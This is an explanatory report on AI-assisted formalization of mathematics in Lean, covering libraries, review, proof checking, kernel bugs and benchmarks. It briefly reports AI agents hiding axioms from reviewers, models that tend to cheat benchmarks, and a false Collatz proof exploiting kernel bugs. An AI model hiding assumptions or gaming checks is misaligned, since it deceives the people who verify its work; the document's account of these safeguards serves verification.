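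Better presentation can make it faster to check a Lean translation against the original. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* puts the original text of each statement next to the Lean version and lets readers click through to the definitions. According to the site, people still need to verify that the two match.

### Correct code that is hard to reuse

When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled and passed his checks. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

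Sebastian Ullrich of the Lean FRO counted 60,475 files in the code, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, and they are typically about a third as long as Mathlib's (Ullrich (2026)). This is probably because Prove2Me, the platform that coordinated the agents, gives each significant theorem its own file. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated each other's work. The platform made the proof possible, but splitting it into so many files probably made it awkward for people to read.

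The intermediate theorems are less useful than one might expect from their number. Asher found that some apply only to Frey curves, the curves that appear in this argument, while the original papers prove something more general. The narrower versions are enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but don't help a number theorist who wants the general result.

Buzzard is continuing his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, for which he has a grant of about £1 million over five years. The project follows a more modern proof, adds basic objects of number theory to Mathlib, and will include a document that lets people explore the argument. He thinks Anthropic's code reveals essentially nothing mathematically, because number theorists were already sure of the theorem, but he was excited by how quickly AI can now formalize difficult mathematics.

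The sphere packing project had a worse experience. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize Viazovska's results while a team of mathematicians was already working on them. The team, which includes members of the EPFL project, published a report in April on combining its own work with the AI's in eight dimensions. But *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that cleaning up the AI's code took more effort than it was worth, and that the team did better by throwing it away and starting again, still with a lot of help from AI.

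### Should mathematicians formalize everything now?

Avigad and colleagues, seven prominent Lean users, want nearly all of mathematics in formal libraries, but they oppose formalizing it as fast as possible. Most published theorems are not seriously in doubt, so a formal version is valuable mainly if people use it to generalize results, connect fields or improve definitions. They argue that a bad formalization is worse than none, because it wastes money and could discourage people from doing it properly. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarizes the values they propose for any formal library. One is to avoid accepting bad code with a plan to fix it later.

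On the other side, Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, argues that autoformalization already works at scale and that mathematicians should use it to build a library of all known mathematics. There is a good case for hurrying, because AI systems write proofs faster than referees can read them and many of the proofs are wrong. Rammal and colleagues point to First Proof, a 2026 challenge in which language models quickly produced dozens of solutions to research questions, most of them subtly wrong. Lean can reject incorrect proofs however ugly the code is. Avigad and colleagues accept that this mattered for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, where the written proof is mostly incomprehensible but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

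The existing literature has errors too. Although Buzzard is one of the seven, he looks forward to machines checking the Langlands program, a large area of number theory in which some papers rely on results that are merely "known to the experts". Delaying those checks gives later papers more time to build on any mistakes. If AI keeps improving, replacing ugly code should get easier.

It seems right to hurry when the aim is to check a result, because the code can be discarded afterwards. Definitions that other people will build on deserve more care, since every later theorem inherits their flaws. The claim that bad code is worse than none seems too strong, given that both the sphere packing team and Buzzard carried on. But they were established researchers with projects under way, and a student might well have given up. Formalizing well also doesn't have to take long. According to Alonso, the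 seven think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years.

### Two routes into a shared library

A formalization is most useful when it joins a library that other people already use. To join Mathlib, it has to pass human review. When the Mathlib Initiative began work in October 2025, about 300 proposed additions were waiting, and the median wait was around two weeks. It set a target for September 2026 that contributors would get a response within a week in 90% of review rounds, measured from when they submit code or finish the changes a reviewer asked for.

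The Initiative does not seem to have announced whether it met the target. Its job was hard because AI tools make proposals easier to write, and thequantummilkman notes that the number of open proposals has been rising. Mathlib had 28 maintainers in January 2025 (Rothgang, 2025, *Scaling mathlib*) and still had 28 in August 2026. AutoformBot's 26 books came to about 484,000 lines, roughly as much as Mathlib added in a year. Even if the Initiative met its target, human reviewers could not keep up with a few systems like AutoformBot.

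The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating Tau Ceti as a single, coherent library in which AI writes all the code.

| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Contributors propose, maintainers decide | People write and review a roadmap |
| Code | People, some with AI help | AI agents |
| Review | People | AI agents, using rules that people wrote |
| Aim | Carefully curated mathematics | Correct code that others can build on |
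| Main constraint | Reviewers' time | Trust in the definitions, cost of running AI |

According to Lean FRO and Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti*, AI reviewers check code for misstated theorems, empty statements and difficulties that an agent has moved elsewhere instead of solving. They also judge whether the code is general, well documented and free of duplication, and they can block it or ask for changes. The organizers are testing the reviewers by having people and AI systems compare different reviews of the same code.

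Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions, and AI agents repair its code when Mathlib changes. Its organizers will not submit the results to Mathlib, because that would only lengthen the queue there, but Mathlib contributors may adapt them. If a student registers a formalization project and needs it to be the only one on its topic, the organizers will try to remove the overlapping material from Tau Ceti.

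The organizers admit AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They are working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions, and they expect trust to grow as agents prove more theorems that connect the definitions to other mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups will be a good test, because Axiom's formal statement is in Tau Ceti. Contributors pay for the AI that writes their code, but the project has almost no budget for reviews. The organizers hope large contributors will eventually pay for them.

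The Mathlib Initiative has also launched Formal Frontier, which uses AI agents to turn mathematical texts into formal libraries. According to Backlist's *Formal Frontier* entry, the project aims to make autoformalization useful to researchers while keeping the work open source. Alonso reports that it had published 41 libraries by October 2026. Because it produces separate libraries, it is closer to AutoformBot than to Tau Ceti, and it may share AutoformBot's problem that separately written libraries can define the same object in incompatible ways.

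## Checking proofs and building datasets and benchmarks

A proof from a stranger or an AI agent needs more checking than one from a trusted colleague. In everyday work, users can rely on the blue double check marks that the editor shows next to a proved theorem. But a Lean file can contain code that misleads the user or exploits bugs, and Lean's reference manual classifies unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. This is reasonable, given that AutoformBot's agents hid axioms from their reviewers.

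### How to check an untrusted proof

1. Compile the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot change other files. Lean can run programs while it compiles a file, so a malicious proof could alter the statement it is supposed to prove.
2. List the axioms that the proof depends on with the command `#print axioms`. If any step uses `sorry`, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`.
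3. Compare the proof with a trusted formal statement using Comparator.
4. Recheck the proof with at least one independent kernel.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling in a sandbox | Failed proofs, tampering with other files | Hidden axioms, altered definitions |
| Listing axioms | Missing steps and extra axioms, however deep in the code | A proof of the wrong theorem, code that bypasses the kernel |
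| Comparator with Lean's kernel | Altered statements or definitions, code that bypasses the kernel | Kernel bugs, mistakes in the trusted statement |
| Independent kernels | Bugs in a single kernel | Separate bugs in every kernel used, mistakes in the trusted statement |

Comparator can do all of this in one run, and recent versions of Lean include it. According to its instructions, users should not compile the untrusted file themselves first, because the file could tamper with the trusted statement before Comparator reads it.

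The user needs two files. `Challenge` contains the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. `Solution` comes from the untrusted source and contains the same theorem with a real proof. For the theorem that factorials are positive, the configuration would look like this:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["factorial_pos"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
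  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

- `challenge_module` and `solution_module` name the two files.
- `theorem_names` lists the theorems that Comparator should check.
- `permitted_axioms` lists the axioms a proof may use. The three here are standard in Lean. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, which is Lean's version of the axiom of choice.
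- `enable_nanoda` adds a second check by nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust.

Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox and checks that every definition the statement depends on is the same in each. If `Solution` defined the factorial of every number as 1, Comparator would reject it at this step. It then checks the axioms and runs all of `Solution` through Lean's kernel.

Some challenges ask the solver to supply a definition, which the user lists in an extra field, `definition_names`. For example, one might ask for a definition of `Answer`, meant to be either true or false, and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to `Answer`. A solver could define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so somebody has to read the definition.

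### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with help from AI. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reported that the proof exploited a kernel bug that could be used to prove anything. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Nanoda did not share the bug, but its old version had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the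 nanoda bug.

Lean (2026) acknowledged in the release notes for the fix that Comparator gave no protection, and urged anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, used the episode to criticize Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He concedes that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too, but he thinks Lean's kernel does too much. The July bug was in the code for inductive types, which define objects such as lists by the rules for building them. Isabelle and related systems derive these types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. The derivation is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make the logic inconsistent.

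Paulson also objects to storing proof terms, which take up a lot of memory. In the design he prefers, only the kernel's own functions can create a theorem, so there is no need to keep the proof. Lean's defenders value proof terms because another kernel can recheck them. Paulson replied that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

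De Moura answered some of this, without naming Paulson, in a postmortem published two days later. He considered the bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Proof terms are valuable because a kernel can check them in a separate process without trusting the rest of Lean, and getting the false proof past two kernels had taken two different bugs. De Moura also rejected a suggestion to restrict the Lean feature that the false proof had used, because attackers could get around the restriction and the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself.

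Paulson's point about independent checkers soon looked weaker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to help the Lean FRO find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that nanoda could stop a false proof, though the mistakes came from a deliberate search and so aren't evidence that it has ever done so in practice. According to Lean's later release notes, some of the bugs affected Comparator unless the user had turned on a checker such as nanoda.

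Paulson's complaint about the size of Lean's kernel holds up better, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic that the kernel has to check. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic types, which is close to what Paulson recommends.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. `lake check` rechecks a project with the official kernel in a sandbox, and `lake check --paranoid` uses the additional kernels too.

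Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. According to De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, this means that they can all be true together, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Its checking algorithm therefore cannot contain a programming mistake like the one in July.

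The guarantee still depends on a few assumptions. The set theory has to be consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have meant it accepted an invalid proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche with a proof that it follows the same algorithm, reduces this last risk because the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

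Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, tests each one on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late 2026 con-leche made no mistakes but gave no verdict on three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones.

Con-leche's most prominent use so far came in November 2026, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and people used the tool to check it. Independent kernels matter more for a proof like this than for most, because AI has become good at finding kernel bugs and so much depends on the answer. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

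Size is now the main obstacle to checking proofs. One project has more than 50 million lines, roughly four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura says the current way of using external kernels does not scale to projects this large. The Lean FRO is working on more compact files and on rechecking only what has changed.

### Two datasets the fund paid for

None of these kernels can check whether the trusted statement is right. People have to write and audit it, and two of the fund's dataset projects show how much work that takes.

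Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes Kevin Buzzard's plan to formalize the statements of hundreds of recent theorems from top journals. According to Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, the grant pays for two years of work and four researchers. The team chooses a paper, finds or writes a Lean definition for everything the main theorem mentions, and then writes the theorem's statement in Lean. It does not have to prove the theorem, so it puts `sorry` in place of the proof.

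In December 2025, Buzzard told Vasily Ilin in a chat thread that nothing was public yet because it would be silly to publish ten statements (Ilin and Buzzard (2025), *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*). By late 2026 the team had released 50, all from papers published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in the 2020s. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* puts this at around 20% of the journal's papers since 2020 and invites others to formalize more. Getting near 100% would be very hard because many papers mention objects that take a lot of work to define, such as the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold.

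Fifty is well short of hundreds, though the project has time left. The team has also added many new definitions to Mathlib. These may be more useful than the dataset, since Mathlib's reviewers have checked them and anyone can now build on them.

AI has started proving the theorems too. Lean's public leaderboard includes problems whose names start with `annals_`, presumably from this dataset. By late November 2026, Axiom's AI prover had solved at least seven of them, including the rectangular peg problem, which is about finding four points on any smooth closed curve that form a rectangle of a given shape. As with the classification of finite simple groups, the proofs also partly check the statements.

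The other project connects Mathlib to the L-Functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online number theory reference with more than a billion concrete facts. MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* illustrates how this would help with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relies on a certain curve having only finitely many rational points. Computer algebra systems can verify this easily, but nobody could realistically do it with pencil and paper.

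The team wants Lean users to be able to search the database and bring in its facts as unproved assertions. David Roe, one of the leaders, argues that a person or AI looking for a proof may consider a huge number of facts but will use only a few, so only those few need formal proofs. Until someone supplies those proofs, a final proof that relies on the database should fail Comparator's axiom check, as a cautious user would want.

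*Lean and the LMFDB* (Roe, 2024) also proposed writing formal definitions for as many of the database's objects as possible, offering Lean code to download from its pages, and building tactics that search it for examples and counterexamples. Birkbeck and Roe (2025) opened the work on definitions to contributors in October 2025, when it became possible to link the database's explanations of terms to the matching definitions in Mathlib.

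According to Roe's MIT slides from June 2026, some of the explanations had these links, but Lean downloads were still only a hope. Some sections of the database are systematically searched for errors, but its checks follow no common standard. Claims that a list is complete will be especially hard to formalize, because proving that no other curve has some property is much harder than checking that each curve on the list does.

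### Building a benchmark

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tests how well AI models can formalize proofs from 24 textbooks and other advanced sources. The team chose theorems that go beyond Mathlib but are close enough to it for a model to make progress. Some of its members had also worked on AutoformBot.

Experts with at least a PhD wrote the formal statements and the definitions they needed. Another expert reviewed each one, and then Arnal and colleagues reviewed it again with help from AI. This produced 341 tasks with 1,155 missing proofs. Most tasks have one missing proof, but the largest has 59. A model gets credit for a task only if it completes every missing proof in it.

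The model receives the formal statement, the textbook's proof, a search tool for Mathlib and a way to run Lean. It has no internet access and a budget of $200 per task. When it finishes, the grader copies only its proof files into a fresh workspace and runs Comparator and nanoda. Arnal and colleagues consider this strictness necessary because many leading models tend to cheat.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Typical cost relative to the cheapest model |
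|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 9.7 |

The cost column covers only the 129 tasks that every model solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Claude Fable 5's score at a small fraction of the price, which matters to anyone who wants to formalize whole libraries. The scores also seem fairly reliable. When Arnal and colleagues ran two of the models three times on 72 tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

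Tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the tasks that any other model solved, and 59 tasks were not solved by any of the nine models. Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on whether a model can build the supporting theory that Mathlib lacks. In GPT-6 Astra's solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs used was in supporting definitions and lemmas. The longer GPT-6 Astra's solution to a task, the fewer models solved that task (correlation −0.84).

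This evidence is not conclusive, since hard theorems tend to need longer proofs anyway, but a separate experiment strengthens the conclusion. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook's proof and 200 without it, so a lack of mathematical knowledge probably did not hold it back. Being able to run Lean mattered far more. On the 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools but only 4 when it could not test its code.

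Anyone can propose a problem or submit a solution to the Lean FRO's public leaderboard. There is no common budget, so the scores compare whole systems rather than models under equal conditions. According to Lean's description, problems should be hard but usually not open, and should need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. A solution counts if Comparator accepts it. The organizers say they don't measure whether the code is readable or reusable.

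AutoformBench does not measure this either, so a model could lead both rankings while writing code that Mathlib's reviewers would reject, even though the fund's other projects most need reusable code.

### How benchmarks go wrong

*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, points out that benchmarks can also contain formal statements that don't match the original problems. In Lean versions of ProofNet, a well-known benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, 31.8% of the entries had errors.

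One of AutoformBench's source textbooks leaves out two factors of ½ in a formula for the minimum of a function. In the simplest case where this matters, the printed formula gives −2 instead of −1. Arnal and colleagues corrected the formal statement, and GPT-6 Astra proved it. No model solved 59 of the tasks, so their statements have not been checked by a proof, and a few could be impossible because of similar mistakes.

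Leaked solutions are another danger, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Benchmark designers have tried several defenses:

- Keep the problems private. Epoch AI reports results from ProofBench, which ranks models on 100 private problems.
- Use problems that nobody has solved. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, collected 2,615 formal statements, of which 1,029 were open conjectures.
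- Delay publication. Lean's leaderboard lets people keep their solutions private or release them two months after acceptance.

Outsiders cannot audit private problems, and mistakes in the formal statement of an open conjecture are harder to notice because nobody knows a proof.

Even a correct benchmark with no leaks may not stay useful for long. In an early version of Lean's leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By late November 2026, Axiom's prover led with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had settled only in 2025. Some of the increase comes from new problems, but the organizers had hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the original set at launch. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues respond to this with a benchmark that they keep updating.

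AutoformBench may soon be too easy to be useful, since GPT-6 Astra had already solved 82% of it when the benchmark came out. Lowering the budget per task would keep it useful for a while, because models that eventually solve the same problems can still differ greatly in cost. Arnal and colleagues next want to test whether an agent can notice that several theorems need the same missing theory, build it once and reuse it.
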